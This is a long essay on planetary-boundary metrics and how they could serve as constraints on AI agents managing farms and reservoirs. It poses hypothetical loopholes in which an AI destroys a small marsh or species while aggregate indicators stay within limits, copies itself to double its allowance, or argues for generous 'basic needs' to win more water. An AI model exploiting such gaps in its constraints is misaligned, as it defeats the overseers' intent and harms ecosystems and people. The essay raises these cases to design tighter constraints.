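The map is less detailed than its one-kilometre squares suggest. Newbold and colleagues didn't have enough data to fit a separate model for each biome, so each square's score is based on its land use, people and roads, and on how wildlife responded to such pressures elsewhere. Flooded grasslands were among the least studied habitats. The model doesn't include pollution from upstream, so a remote wetland ruined by nitrate could appear on the map as intact. Newbold and colleagues also suspect they overestimated intactness in general, because they left out delayed effects and because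 people had already disturbed many of their "natural" comparison sites.

The 90 per cent limit was the weakest part. Moving the limit within the accepted range of 30 to 90 per cent greatly changes the share of land beyond it, and Newbold and colleagues called for urgent work on how the index relates to the functioning of the Earth system.

### The share of plant growth that people use

In 2023 Richardson and colleagues replaced the index with the human appropriation of net primary production, or HANPP. Net primary production is the plant matter that grows in a year, minus what the plants use themselves. Suppose a hectare of natural grassland would grow 10 tonnes. A farmer turns it into a wheat field, which grows only 8 tonnes, and the farmer harvests 6 of them. People have prevented 2 tonnes of growth and taken another 6, so HANPP is 80 per cent, and 2 tonnes are left for the other living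 things on the hectare.

Researchers can estimate HANPP from harvest statistics, satellite images and vegetation models without counting any animals, and it covers every kind of land ecosystem in the same unit. But it doesn't depend on which species are present. If hunters shot every monkey in a forest, the trees would go on growing and HANPP would stay at zero. If the AI drained the wetland and planted trees that grew as much as the reeds had, and nobody harvested them, HANPP would again be zero, though the ducks and fish would be gone. Nitrate that kills the fish might even increase plant growth.

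A global figure for HANPP also gives most weight to the places where plants grow fastest. An AI could ruin a large desert and barely change the world total, because so little grew there.

Even the global total is uncertain. Globaïa puts the human share at 21 per cent for 2026, while *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord*, an article in the Swedish environmental magazine Miljö & Utveckling, reports about a quarter from the same assessment. Both figures are far above the limit of 10 per cent.

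In *Breaching planetary boundaries*, Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues (2025) mapped HANPP place by place. They used LPJmL, a computer model of the world's vegetation, to simulate every year since 1600 on a grid with cells of half a degree of latitude and longitude. For each cell they calculated HANPP and EcoRisk, which estimates how far people have disrupted the ecosystem. They set local limits for both measures by comparing them with independent indicators of ecosystem health, and added up the area of land beyond those limits.

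They found that 60 per cent of the world's land was past its local limit and 38 per cent was already at high risk. According to Sakschewski and colleagues, a cell counts if it exceeds the limit for either HANPP or EcoRisk, so a place with little harvesting can still count if people have disrupted it in other ways.

The 60 per cent is close to the 58 per cent that Newbold and colleagues found, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. The two maps measure different things, at least about ten years apart, and the areas they mark could overlap on as little as 18 per cent of the land. The real overlap is probably much larger, since Sakschewski and colleagues report that several measures show the same hotspots.

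The cells are also large. One at the equator is about 55 kilometres on each side, or some 3,000 square kilometres. A marsh of 100 square kilometres makes up about 3 per cent of that area, so the AI could destroy the marsh without necessarily pushing the cell past its limit. Mapping reduces the averaging problem but does not remove it, because the figure for each cell is still an average.

### Haze over South Asia

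Aerosols show the same problem with a limit that the world hasn't crossed. Scientists measure haze by its optical depth, τ. The share of direct sunlight from overhead that gets through the haze is

e^(−τ).

An optical depth of 0.25 lets through 78 per cent of the light, and one of 0.7 lets through about half.

The global figure is the difference in optical depth between the two hemispheres. It is about 0.06, within its limit of 0.10. But the optical depth over South Asia is about 0.32, above the regional limit of 0.25. Levke Caesar, who co-leads the yearly assessment, gave these regional figures in an interview with Basu, *State of one planetary boundary critical in India, South Asia*. She also cautioned against turning every global boundary into a national number.

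South Asia covers roughly 2 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere. If its haze fell to the regional limit, the northern average would drop by about 0.07 × 0.02, or 0.0014, too little to change the published global figure. To push the global figure over its limit by itself, the haze over South Asia would have to reach an optical depth of about 2.3, which would let through only a tenth of direct sunlight.

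The global figure is the difference between the two hemispheres' averages, so it can also improve when the air gets worse. Smoke from fires in the Southern Hemisphere, for example, narrows that difference. Clean air in one northern region can also offset dirty air in another, and something like this seems to be happening. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Atmospheric aerosol loading*, emissions have fallen in many richer regions while haze has stayed high or thickened in parts of Asia and Africa. We Don't Have Time lists aerosols as one of only two boundaries to have improved over the past decade, but includes the researchers' warning that the global assessment can hide unsafe levels in some regions.

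The regional limit exists because haze can weaken the monsoon. The Earth Commission's *Aerosol boundary confirmed* (2026), a news item from an international group of scientists, reports that modelling supports the limit and links more haze to severe drought in India. In *A model-based assessment of the regional safe aerosol boundary*, raising the optical depth over South Asia to 0.25 or 0.5 in a climate model cut Indian rainfall by 10 to 20 per cent.

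But that study puts today's optical depth at about 0.14, less than half of Caesar's figure. South Asia is well within its limit by this figure but well beyond it by Caesar's. The 0.14 may describe simulated haze rather than measured haze, or the two figures may be averages over different areas and seasons. An engineer who gave an AI this limit would have to make sure that the limit and the measurements compared with it came from the same method.

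### Counting disturbed rivers and soils

The averaging problem was plainest for fresh water, because the original limit was a world total of 4,000 cubic kilometres a year. If the world had ten equal river basins, each could safely supply 400 cubic kilometres. If people took 500 from each of five basins and 20 from each of the others, the total would be 2,600, which is well within the limit and about what the world was actually using in 2009. Yet half the basins would be overdrawn, and the water left unused in the other half wouldn't help their fish.

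Richardson and colleagues replaced the total with a new control variable, the share of land where river flow is disturbed. For each cell of a world map, they used models to find the normal range of flow in each month before industrialisation. A cell counts as disturbed when its flow for the month is lower than in 95 per cent of those earlier years, or higher than in 95 per cent of them. They did the same for soil moisture.

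This is a real improvement. Plentiful water in one basin can no longer make up for a shortage in another.

The limit for rivers allows 12.9 per cent of land to be disturbed, but most of that allowance covers natural variation rather than damage. The normal range excludes the most extreme 5 per cent of conditions at each end, so about a tenth of the land would count as disturbed in an average month even if nobody had built a dam or a pump. The current figure of 22.6 per cent is more than twice that natural level.

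Living nature has no such baseline for how much land may exceed its local limit. Stenzel and colleagues reported that 60 per cent of land had done so, but they left the search for a planetary threshold to future research. According to Mongabay's *Global biodiversity is in crisis, but how bad is it* (2022), however, ecologists can define clear thresholds for biodiversity loss in some local and regional ecosystems.

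### What a count of places still permits

Let x_i be the intactness of region i, ℓ_i its local limit and w_i its share of the land. An average, a count and a third measure, which adds up how far each region has fallen below its limit, are then:

average = Σ w_i x_i

count = the sum of w_i over every region where x_i < ℓ_i

shortfall = Σ w_i × max(0, ℓ_i − x_i)

The table applies them to the ten regions, each with a local limit of 90.

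| State of the ten regions | Average | Count | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| All at 89 | 89 | 100% | 1 |
| All at 95 | 95 | 0% | 0 |

The count includes the ruined region, but whether the AI has broken its rule depends on how much land the rule allows to fall below the limit. If the allowance is 10 per cent or more, the AI can destroy the region without breaking the rule. The count also treats a region at 89 the same as a region at 0, so slight damage everywhere counts as ten times worse than the destruction of one region. Once a region is below its limit, further damage there does not raise the count. The shortfall, by contrast, is larger when one region is destroyed than when every region is slightly damaged, and no surplus elsewhere can reduce it.

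An allowance of zero would protect every region, but rivers could not meet it, since droughts and floods happen without people. For living nature, its effect depends on the size of the regions. With ten huge regions, the AI could still plough much of each, but if every hectare were a region, every wheat field would be a breach. Newbold and colleagues add that the 90 per cent limit may not suit areas much smaller than a biome, and should probably vary with how sensitive the local wildlife is.

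None of the three measures prevents an AI from substituting one place for another. If it destroys one marsh and restores another of the same size, the total can end up unchanged. But restored ecosystems are often poorer than the originals. In 2012, David Moreno-Mateos and colleagues compared 621 restored and newly built wetlands with natural ones, and found that even after a century their plant and animal communities were still about a quarter short of those in natural wetlands. It would help to use a strict index that gave the second marsh no credit until its original species had recovered, but a fish that lived only in the first marsh would still be lost.

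One such fish is the Devils Hole pupfish, whose only natural home is a single pool in the Nevada desert, smaller than a tennis court. The pool takes up less than a ten-thousandth of one square on the map by Newbold and colleagues. If it dried up, the average, the count, the shortfall and the global freshwater figure would all stay the same at any published precision. Losing the pupfish would add one species to the extinction rate, whose limit allows 80 a year.

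The pupfish nearly lost the pool after a ranch a few kilometres away began pumping groundwater in the late 1960s. The water level fell and exposed part of the rock shelf where the fish spawn. In 1976 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that restricted the pumping to keep enough of the shelf under water. This was a threshold constraint on one pool, measured by its own gauge, so surplus water elsewhere could not satisfy it.

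An engineer could give an AI a list of such places, each with a limit that the AI may not trade against any other. The list would work well for known species, but biologists have described only about two million of an estimated eight million, so the engineer would also have to protect some habitat without knowing what lives there.

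## Who sets the limits, and how is each actor's share decided?

Biologists could tell the court how far the water in Devils Hole could fall before the pupfish lost its spawning shelf, but the judges decided how much of the shelf the ranch had to leave under water. A group of scientists, rather than a court or parliament, set the planetary boundaries. They estimated the danger and also chose how close to it people should go.

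Estimating a risk is a different job from deciding how much of it to accept. Suppose scientists estimate that the chance of eventually losing a large ice sheet is 5 per cent at 350 ppm of carbon dioxide, 20 per cent at 400 ppm and 50 per cent at 450 ppm (the figures are invented). If the estimates are right, they are right for everybody. But the government of a low island, which could lose all its land, may refuse to accept more than 5 per cent, while the government of an inland country that depends on oil may accept 20 per cent. More research on ice won't settle their disagreement, so anyone who sets the limit at 350 ppm is choosing the island's level of acceptable risk over the inland country's.

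### The objection to expert limits

Rockström and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that choosing a safe distance from danger requires a value judgement. Biermann and Kim (2020) complain in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework* that this acknowledgement did not change how the group worked. Almost all its members were natural scientists, none came from the Global South, and they didn't systematically consult governments or civil society.

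Biermann and Kim, who study environmental governance, also worry that the word "boundary" changes who makes the final decision. For example, if people treat a limit on factory pollution in a river as a policy target, elected politicians weigh it against jobs and other needs, and voters can remove them if they choose badly. But if people treat the limit as a fact about nature, experts determine it and politicians only have to enforce it. Some critics call this a "global expertocracy".

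How much it matters who proposes a limit depends on the boundary. Hardly anyone wanted a damaged ozone layer, so it made little difference who proposed that limit. Forests are more contentious, because a requirement to keep 75 per cent of the world's original forest mainly restricts countries that still have forest to clear, many of them poor. European countries cleared much of theirs centuries ago and have farmed the land ever since.

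Steffen and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the planetary boundaries framework "does not dictate how societies should develop" and that political decisions about development must take equity into account. The framework does leave governments free to choose between solar and nuclear power, but the scientists made a decision about risk when they set the carbon dioxide limit at 350 ppm rather than 450.

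In 2019, Jonathan Pickering and Åsa Persson, one of the framework's original authors, proposed a division of labour. Experts would keep formulating boundaries and remain free to warn about risks they find unacceptable. Citizens and governments would debate the values behind the boundaries and negotiate "planetary targets" in repeated rounds. Biermann and Kim call this a forceful defence of the framework but aren't yet convinced that it would work.

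The 2 °C limit on warming came about in roughly this way. German government advisers developed it as a "guard rail" in the 1990s, and in the Paris Agreement of 2015 governments promised to stay well below it. The governments accepted more risk than the scientists would have chosen. By the rough formula given earlier, with 3 °C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, 2 °C corresponds to about 444 ppm, almost at the framework's high-risk line. Even the more ambitious Paris goal of 1.5 °C corresponds to 396 ppm.

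Biermann and Kim still want global targets to come from treaty conferences and United Nations bodies, where poorer countries have votes. Those countries helped keep planetary boundaries out of the final documents of the UN's 2012 conference in Rio and out of the Sustainable Development Goals that followed. Biermann and Kim are right about who should choose the risks that people run, but their argument is weaker for a marsh, because the animals that live there and people who haven't been born can't take part in treaty conferences.

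The objection also applies to whoever writes an AI's constraints. An engineer at a private company has less claim to choose an acceptable risk for a river valley than Rockström's group had to choose one for the world, because the group at least published its reasoning and faced its critics. The engineer should record the estimate of the danger separately from δ, the accepted risk of a breach, and name the body that chose δ, so that people can challenge either one separately.

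### Whom the limits serve

Rockström and colleagues proposed a safe operating space "for humanity". Their boundaries protect forests and rivers because people depend on a stable Earth, so losses that people could live with do not count.

In *Safe, just and sufficient space*, Ziegler, Gerten and Döll (2016) tried to give other living things their own claim to fresh water. They used the old limit of 4,000 cubic kilometres a year and estimated that people were consuming about 1,600, which on the usual reading left 2,400 to spare. They objected to calling this water spare, because fish live in it and riverside trees drink it.

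They rely on the philosopher Paul Taylor, who argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every organism has a good of its own and deserves equal moral consideration, a view called biocentrism. Since people can't live without harming other organisms, Taylor added rules for settling conflicts:

- People may meet their own basic needs.
- Beyond that, the basic needs of plants and animals come before things that people merely want.
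- People may make an exception for something of great cultural importance if they do as little harm as possible.
- They should make up for the harm they do, for example by restoring one river after damming another.

Ziegler and colleagues estimate that a healthy diet takes about 1,075 cubic metres of water per person per year. Rain supplies most of it, and irrigation would have to supply the remaining 1,000 cubic kilometres or so for the 7.3 billion people then alive. Households need to draw about 440 cubic kilometres more, but they would consume less than 100 because most of it flows back to rivers. Basic needs therefore come to about 1,100 cubic kilometres. Taylor's rules would have required people to justify nearly a third of the water they were already consuming, whereas the ordinary limit would have let them more than double their consumption.

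Ziegler and colleagues don't put a number on the new ceiling. The limit of 4,000 assumed that rivers should be in "fair-to-good" condition. Ziegler and colleagues would aim for "good-to-very good", which leaves less water for people, but hydrologists know little about how much water each kind of river life needs. The proposal also leaves open whether humanity is within its space if some rivers are in good condition and others aren't, which is the averaging problem again.

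The order of priority is the most useful part for an engineer. If an AI runs a reservoir, she could tell it to provide water for drinking and staple crops first, then for the river's fish, and then for golf courses. Ecuador's 2008 constitution ranks water uses in a similar order, with human consumption first, followed by irrigation for food, ecosystems, and then business.

The idea of a basic need is the weak point. Ziegler and colleagues assumed a diet with 20 per cent animal products, which requires 1,075 cubic metres of water. At 10 per cent, the requirement drops to 768 cubic metres. Whoever defines a healthy diet can therefore change the limit by more than a quarter without any new evidence about rivers, and an AI that wants to irrigate more land has a reason to argue for a generous definition.

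### Safe and just boundaries

Rockström, Joyeeta Gupta and colleagues built fairness into the limits themselves in *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (2023), a study by the Earth Commission. A "safe" limit protects the stability of the Earth system, while a "just" limit protects people from significant harm. The stricter of the two applies. Where higher values are worse,

L = min(L_safe, L_just).

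For climate, the safe limit is 1.5 °C of warming, because several tipping points become likely beyond it. But at 1.5 °C, more than 200 million people could live in places with average temperatures people have hardly ever experienced, and more than 500 million could face long-term sea level rise. Rockström, Gupta and colleagues therefore set the just limit at 1 °C, which the world had already passed. They also set a stricter limit for aerosols for reasons of justice. People had exceeded seven of the eight limits that the researchers could quantify globally.

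These limits depend heavily on what counts as significant harm. The supplement to *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* defines it as an existential or irreversible impact on countries, communities or people, such as substantial loss of life, land or livelihood. The existing standards it reviews for the amount of harm differ enormously. Under one, any death above the background rate is significant, while another sets the threshold for a disaster at 10 deaths or 100 displaced people. Cancer researchers commonly work with a risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, which for 8.2 billion people means 8,200 to 820,000 victims. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls a risk severe when at least 10 million people are exposed.

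The authors decided not to choose a cut-off, which is honest, but somebody still had to judge that too many people would suffer at 1.5 °C. An AI instructed to avoid "significant harm" would have to make the same judgement, with no guidance on where between one death and ten million the harm becomes significant.

The first of three criteria, "interspecies justice and Earth system stability", covers other species. The second covers fairness between generations, and the third covers fairness among people alive today. Combining other species and stability in one criterion is convenient because a stable climate is good for most living things, but stability doesn't require saving a rare frog that has no effect on the climate. The authors say that for climate they concentrated on stability. Their definition of harm also mentions only people and groups of people, so the deaths of other animals, however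 many, would not in themselves breach a just limit.

Their limits for living nature give other species more protection. They want largely intact ecosystems to cover 50 to 60 per cent of the land, compared with 45 to 50 per cent now, and they chose this range partly to prevent extinctions. Areas that indigenous communities use lightly can still count as largely intact. On farmland and in towns, at least 20 to 25 per cent of each square kilometre should stay natural or semi-natural. This limit applies at a much finer scale than a map with cells 55 kilometres wide. An AI that farmed 100 hectares would have to leave 20 to 25 of them to wild plants and animals, but it could still drain a small marsh if it had enough hedges to meet the quota.

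Biermann and Kim had criticised the Earth Commission before it published these results. About a third of its members were based in developing countries, an improvement on the 2009 group, but no government or UN body had given it a mandate. The 2023 limits take much more account of poor people, but the commission's experts still chose the limits.

### Dividing a global limit

Even a legitimate global limit doesn't determine how much a country or a farm may use. Somebody has to work that out, a step researchers call downscaling. Steffen and colleagues didn't design the framework for downscaling, though they accepted that decision-makers need limits at the scale at which they act.

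Let L be the global limit and s_i the share of actor i. A complete division satisfies

Σ s_i = L.

Researchers and governments have proposed many ways to choose the shares. Equal division gives every person the same amount. Historical shares, in their simplest form, let each country keep the proportion it uses today, though some people would instead give less to countries that have already used a lot. A capacity-to-pay rule requires larger cuts from richer countries, and a needs-based rule first gives each country what its people require to live decently.

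The nitrogen limit is 62 million tonnes a year, but farmers around the world use 165 million. Two hypothetical countries have 100 million people each. Country A is rich, with 5 per cent of the world's income, and uses 4 million tonnes of nitrogen. Country B is poor, with 0.2 per cent of the world's income, and uses half a million tonnes.

| Rule | Country A (million tonnes a year) | Country B (million tonnes a year) |
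|---|---|---|
| Present use | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| Equal shares per person | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Historical shares | 1.50 | 0.19 |
| Capacity to pay | −1.15 | 0.29 |

With a world population of 8.2 billion, an equal share is about 7.6 kilograms per person. Country B could use 50 per cent more than it does now, while country A would have to cut its use by four-fifths. Under historical shares, every country keeps 62/165, or 38 per cent, of its present use. B would then have to give up most of the fertiliser it uses, although its farmers already have too little. B's equal share is four times as large as its historical share.

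The third rule divides the total cut of 103 million tonnes among countries in proportion to their income. Country A would have to cut 5.15 million tonnes, which is more nitrogen than it uses. It could comply only by giving up nitrogen altogether and paying for further cuts elsewhere.

All of these rules keep the world total at 62 million tonnes, so no measurement of the Earth can show which is correct. Historical shares seem the hardest to defend morally, because they reward the countries that have taken the most. They are also politically tempting, because the countries with the most to lose from another rule are often the most powerful.

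Equal shares ignore differences in what people need, though they look like the simplest rule. Dividing the old freshwater limit equally among 7.3 billion people gives 548 cubic metres each. If a dry country got only 30 per cent of the water for its food from rain, its farmers would need about 750 cubic metres of irrigation water per person, about 200 more than the equal share. In a country where rain watered all the crops, people would use very little of their share. Dividing the water according to need could feed both countries within the same total.

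The dry country could also import its food, and then someone has to decide which country's share should include the water used to grow it. Biermann and Kim describe a study of Switzerland, which found that half the environmental impact of what Swiss residents consume occurs in other countries. If governments count only what happens on their own territory, a rich country can meet its share by moving its dirtiest production abroad. An AI that buys supplies for a food company could do the same by switching to a foreign supplier, so its share has to include the impact of what it buys.

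Some researchers have given up on dividing the limits. In 2012, Måns Nilsson and Åsa Persson tried to work out the European Union's fair share, but concluded that such burden-sharing was neither feasible nor desirable and preferred to work on the main regional causes of damage. A group that set limits for a dry region of western China left out climate change because no region can manage it alone. That was sensible for local planning, but if every region did it, nobody would be responsible for the climate.

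### How countries measure up

Daniel O'Neill and colleagues applied equal shares to about 150 countries in 2018. They compared what each country's residents consume, including imports, with seven per-person limits, and checked whether the country met 11 social goals, such as enough food, schooling and a reasonably satisfied population. No country met its people's basic needs at a level of resource use that the whole world could sustain. Vietnam came closest, exceeding one of the seven limits and meeting six of the goals.

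O'Neill and colleagues found that the world could probably provide food, sanitation and electricity for everyone, and end extreme poverty, without exceeding the limits. More ambitious goals, such as high life satisfaction, would take two to six times the sustainable level of resources if countries keep turning resources into well-being as they do now.

These results depend on the equal-share rule, and two of the seven limits aren't planetary boundaries. Still, it is hard to think of a fair rule under which the richest countries would stay within their limits. In 2025 Andrew Fanning and Kate Raworth published a global update of Raworth's "doughnut", which combines the planetary boundaries with a minimum standard of living. They found that the richest fifth of countries, with 15 per cent of the world's people, cause more than 40 per cent of the yearly overshoot. The poorest two-fifths, with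 42 per cent of the people, suffer more than 60 per cent of the shortfall in basic needs.

### What happens when nobody knows where the danger lies

Even if people agreed on shares, they might not keep to them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played a game for real money in groups of ten.

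Each player received €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in pollution. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip contributed earned every member of the group 5 cents. But if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, a disaster cost every player €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but nobody could enforce the pledges.

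Barrett and Dannenberg told some groups they needed 150 chips. They told others only that the required total lay between 100 and 200, and that a spinning wheel would pick it after the players had contributed, with every value equally likely. They also varied whether players knew the size of the loss in advance or only that it would be between €10 and €20.

| What the players knew | Groups | Average chips contributed | Outcome |
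|---|---|---|---|
| Required total and loss | 10 | 151 | 8 groups avoided disaster |
| Required total only | 10 | 156 | All 10 avoided disaster |
| Loss only | 10 | 77 | Disaster certain for 9 groups, 93% likely for the other |
| Neither | 10 | 80 | Disaster certain for 7 groups, 80–91% likely for the others |

The players lost the spin of the wheel in all four uncertain cases. Not knowing at what point the disaster would occur was ruinous, while uncertainty about its severity did no harm.

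The prices explain why. Suppose the required total is 150 and the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, making 135. The tenth player can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15, so she does. Now suppose the total could be anything from 100 to 200. Above 100, each chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to her on average. With the ordinary benefit of 5 cents, the chip is worth 20 cents to her but costs €1. It is worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone would gain if everyone bought more, but each player does better by leaving it to the others. The 100 cheap chips aren't enough, because they bring the group only to the bottom of the range, where disaster is still certain.

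When players knew the required total, 98 per cent contributed at least as much as they had pledged. The two failures happened because two people gave far less than they had pledged. When players didn't know the total, they proposed higher targets, about 167 chips on average, but most of them then broke their pledges.

Students who play once for a few euros may not behave as governments would. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tried a more realistic game in which 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds and could see what the others had given. Groups that knew the required total had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 42 per cent for groups that didn't. Not knowing the total still made failure more likely, though no longer nearly certain.

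Halfway through the game, some groups learned that the range had narrowed. Their chance of avoiding disaster was 61 per cent when the new range was 108 to 132 dollars, and 38 per cent when it was 84 to 156. With only ten groups in each condition, the improvement to 61 per cent could be luck. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which no group succeeded when the required total lay between 140 and 160 chips, and four in ten did when it lay between 145 and 155.

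Climate scientists can't be that precise. Their range for carbon dioxide is 100 ppm wide, and most of the other boundaries probably have no associated tipping point. Governments therefore aren't frightened into cooperating by a planetary boundary the way the students were by the known total.

Barrett and Dannenberg suggest using a treaty to create the missing penalty. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Each country was then better off joining, as long as enough others joined. People who deploy an AI can act more directly, by shutting the system down or blocking any action that would exceed its share, but only if the AI has a share.

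### Shares for AI agents

An order to keep the world's nitrogen use below 62 million tonnes forbids no particular act. If the AI on the farm upstream of the wetland spreads another 10 tonnes, it adds less than a millionth of the limit, and it can't know whether those 10 tonnes belong to its farm or to someone else's. A constraint that the AI can follow has two parts:

x_i ≤ s_i for every actor i, and Σ s_i ≤ L,

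where x_i is what actor i uses. The engineer can enforce the first part on her own AI. The second part involves every other actor, so she can't guarantee it.

She might let the AI work out a fair share for itself. Suppose the AIs that manage agriculture in the two imaginary countries both do this. Country A's AI chooses historical shares and allows itself 1.50 million tonnes. Country B's chooses equal shares and allows itself 0.76 million. Either rule would keep the world within the limit if every country followed it, and both AIs keep to their shares. But together they use 2.26 million tonnes, compared with 1.51 million if both followed the equal rule and 1.69 million if both followed the historical one.

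This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Let a_i and b_i be actor i's shares under two rules that each add up to L. If every actor picks whichever rule gives it more, then

Σ max(a_i, b_i) > L

unless the two rules agree for everyone. Like the thousand farms on the lake, the AIs can each stay within a defensible amount and still exceed the limit together. They don't have to be selfish for this to happen. It is enough that their developers sincerely hold different views about fairness, and that people tend to find the rule that favours them the fairest.

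A single body has to assign all the shares, as fisheries authorities do when they divide a total catch into quotas. It also has to decide who counts as an actor. Equal shares work for people because nobody can copy a person. If each AI agent received an equal share of a river's water, a company could double its allowance by running a second copy of its agent. Shares should therefore belong to people, firms or pieces of land, and all the agents working for one holder should draw on that holder's share.

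A fair share of the 62 million tonnes isn't enough to protect the wetland, because one farm's nitrate can ruin it even when the world is within its limit. The farm's AI also needs a share set by whoever manages the river, based on how much nitrate the wetland can take, and it has to obey the stricter of the two.

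## What should an agent do when a limit is already exceeded?

Suppose the AI that runs the farm must keep the river below 2 milligrams of nitrate nitrogen per litre, but the gauge reads 4 on the AI's first morning. A threshold constraint applies to every reading, including the first, so no plan can satisfy it. The AI violates the constraint whether it spreads no fertiliser or empties a tanker of it into the river, so the constraint gives it no basis for choosing between them.

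An AI ordered to keep the Earth within all nine planetary boundaries would have this problem from its first day, since people have already crossed seven of them. Mathematicians call such a constraint infeasible. The AI's response would depend on details of its software that the engineer may never have thought about. One planning program might find no permitted plan and shut down in the middle of the season. Another might drop the constraint and go back to growing as much wheat as possible.

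### A cap on expected cost

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error, with a number called the reward to tell it how well it is doing. Engineers who want such an AI to respect a limit often describe its task as a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. The AI collects a reward R for what people want and runs up a cost C for what they want it to avoid. In the version in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it has to find the policy that makes

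E[R] as large as possible, subject to E[C] ≤ κ,

where E is the average over everything that might happen and κ is the cap.

This kind of constraint still works when a river is already over its limit. Suppose the limit is 2 milligrams, the river starts at 4, and the AI can lower the reading by at most 0.5 a year. If it cleans the river as fast as it can, the readings are 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and then 2, so the yearly excesses add up to 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 5. No policy can meet a cap of 4 on that total. A cap of 5 requires the fastest possible cleanup, and a cap of 8 lets the AI work more slowly.

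However, a cap on the total treats very different histories as equal. In a clean river, a single year at 7 also adds 5 to the total, and it might kill every fish. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter constraint that must hold at every time step. This constraint would rule out the year at 7, but no policy can satisfy it in a river that starts at 4.

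Setting the cap too low has a stranger effect. Many training methods turn the cap into a price λ, so that the AI maximises

R − λ × (C − κ),

and they raise λ for as long as the cost stays above the cap. If some policy can meet the cap, λ normally settles down. If none can, λ goes on rising until wheat counts for almost nothing and the AI does whatever lowers the nitrate most. The engineer wanted a limit on what the AI does, and she has given it a goal.

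Better algorithms don't remove this problem. *CSPO* (2026) describes a method for changing a policy that breaks its constraint into one that meets it, without the overshooting that standard methods can produce. But the method corrects the policy during training, and it requires that some policy can meet the constraint. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives an upper bound on how much practice an AI needs to learn a good policy with no violations. The bound grows with 1/ζ², where ζ measures how much room the constraint leaves. Halving the room quadruples the bound, and with no room left the bound is infinite. If people accept small violations, the bound no longer depends on ζ.

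### A stock that obeys its limit and is already doomed

An AI can also be in trouble before it crosses a limit. Suppose a lake holds x tonnes of fish, which increase by

0.5x × (1 − x/100)

tonnes a year, and the villagers need to catch at least 10 tonnes a year. Scientists have set a minimum of 25 tonnes for the stock.

With 26 tonnes in the lake, the rule is satisfied. But 26 tonnes of fish add only 9.6 tonnes a year, and the villagers take 10. The stock falls to 25.6 after one year, 25.1 after two and 24.6 after three. The decline then speeds up, because fewer fish produce fewer young, and in the thirteenth year there aren't 10 tonnes left to catch. The stock can support the villagers only if its growth is at least 10, which requires

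0.5x × (1 − x/100) ≥ 10, or x between about 27.6 and 72.4.

A stock above 72.4 would shrink to that level and stay there, so any stock of 27.6 or more is safe. If the stock is between 25 and 27.6, the AI is obeying the rule now but is certain to break it later.

Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, deals with this situation. Its main concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which some course of action keeps a system within its limits indefinitely. Here the kernel is every stock of 27.6 tonnes or more. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) calls the kernel the largest safe set, because failure is unavoidable from any state outside it. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a single policy, between states that satisfy the constraint now and states from which the policy will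 keep satisfying it.

The threshold constraint stated earlier has a gap because it checks the limits only up to some final time T. If T is two years, the AI can start with 26 tonnes, let the villagers take their 10 and finish with 25.1 without ever breaking the rule. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) closes this gap in a model of the whole planet by also requiring the system to be in its viability kernel at time T. Any AI with a fixed planning period needs this extra condition, because otherwise it may leave the lake in a state from which nobody can save it.

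The kernel depends on what people need as well as on the fish. If the villagers need 11 tonnes a year, the smallest safe stock rises from 27.6 to 32.7. If they need more than 12.5, the most the lake can ever produce, the kernel is empty. A single number for the stock can't show how the kernel changes with people's needs.

Suppose the stock has already fallen to 20 tonnes. It now grows by 8 tonnes a year, so it can recover only if the villagers catch less than 8.

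| Yearly catch until the stock is back in the kernel | Years needed | Total catch given up (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 7 | 5 | 15 |
| 7.9 | 13 | 27 |
| 8 | never | no end |

The villagers would give up the least fish under a complete ban, but they would go hungry for a year. If they had cut their catch to 7 tonnes when the stock was at 26, one year of the smaller catch would have been enough, and they would have given up only 3 tonnes. Carbon dioxide seems to behave similarly. In *On our rapidly shrinking capacity to comply with the planetary boundaries*, Mathias (2017) applied viability theory to a climate limit of 550 ppm for this century and found that the carbon stock is easier to control earlier than later.

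*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) gives two options for a state outside the kernel. People can study how the system might recover after a breach, or they can redefine the problem by changing the limits. The paper's example is a lake that must stay clear while the farmers around it earn a living. The lake is outside the kernel when even the strictest controls would lead to murky water or ruined farmers.

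### Can the safe region still be reached?

Once a limit is exceeded, people need to know which states they can still reach. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) sorts all possible states by what can be reached from them. It compares the Earth to a boat on a river. The boat drifts with the current, which stands for what happens without any special policy, and people can row against it where it is weak enough. The sunlit part of the river stands for states within all the limits, and the dark part for the rest.

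| Region | Within the limits now? | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Yes | Stay within the limits without rowing |
| Glade | Yes | Row to a shelter without crossing a limit |
| Lake | Yes | Row forever to stay within the limits, or cross a limit for a while to reach a shelter |
| Backwater | Yes | Row forever to stay within the limits, with no shelter in reach |
| Dark upstream | No | Reach a shelter |
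| Dark downstream | No | Reach a backwater but no shelter |
| Eddy | Sometimes | Return within the limits again and again, but never stay |
| Abyss | Sometimes | Only delay ending up in a trench |
| Trench | No | Never get back within the limits |

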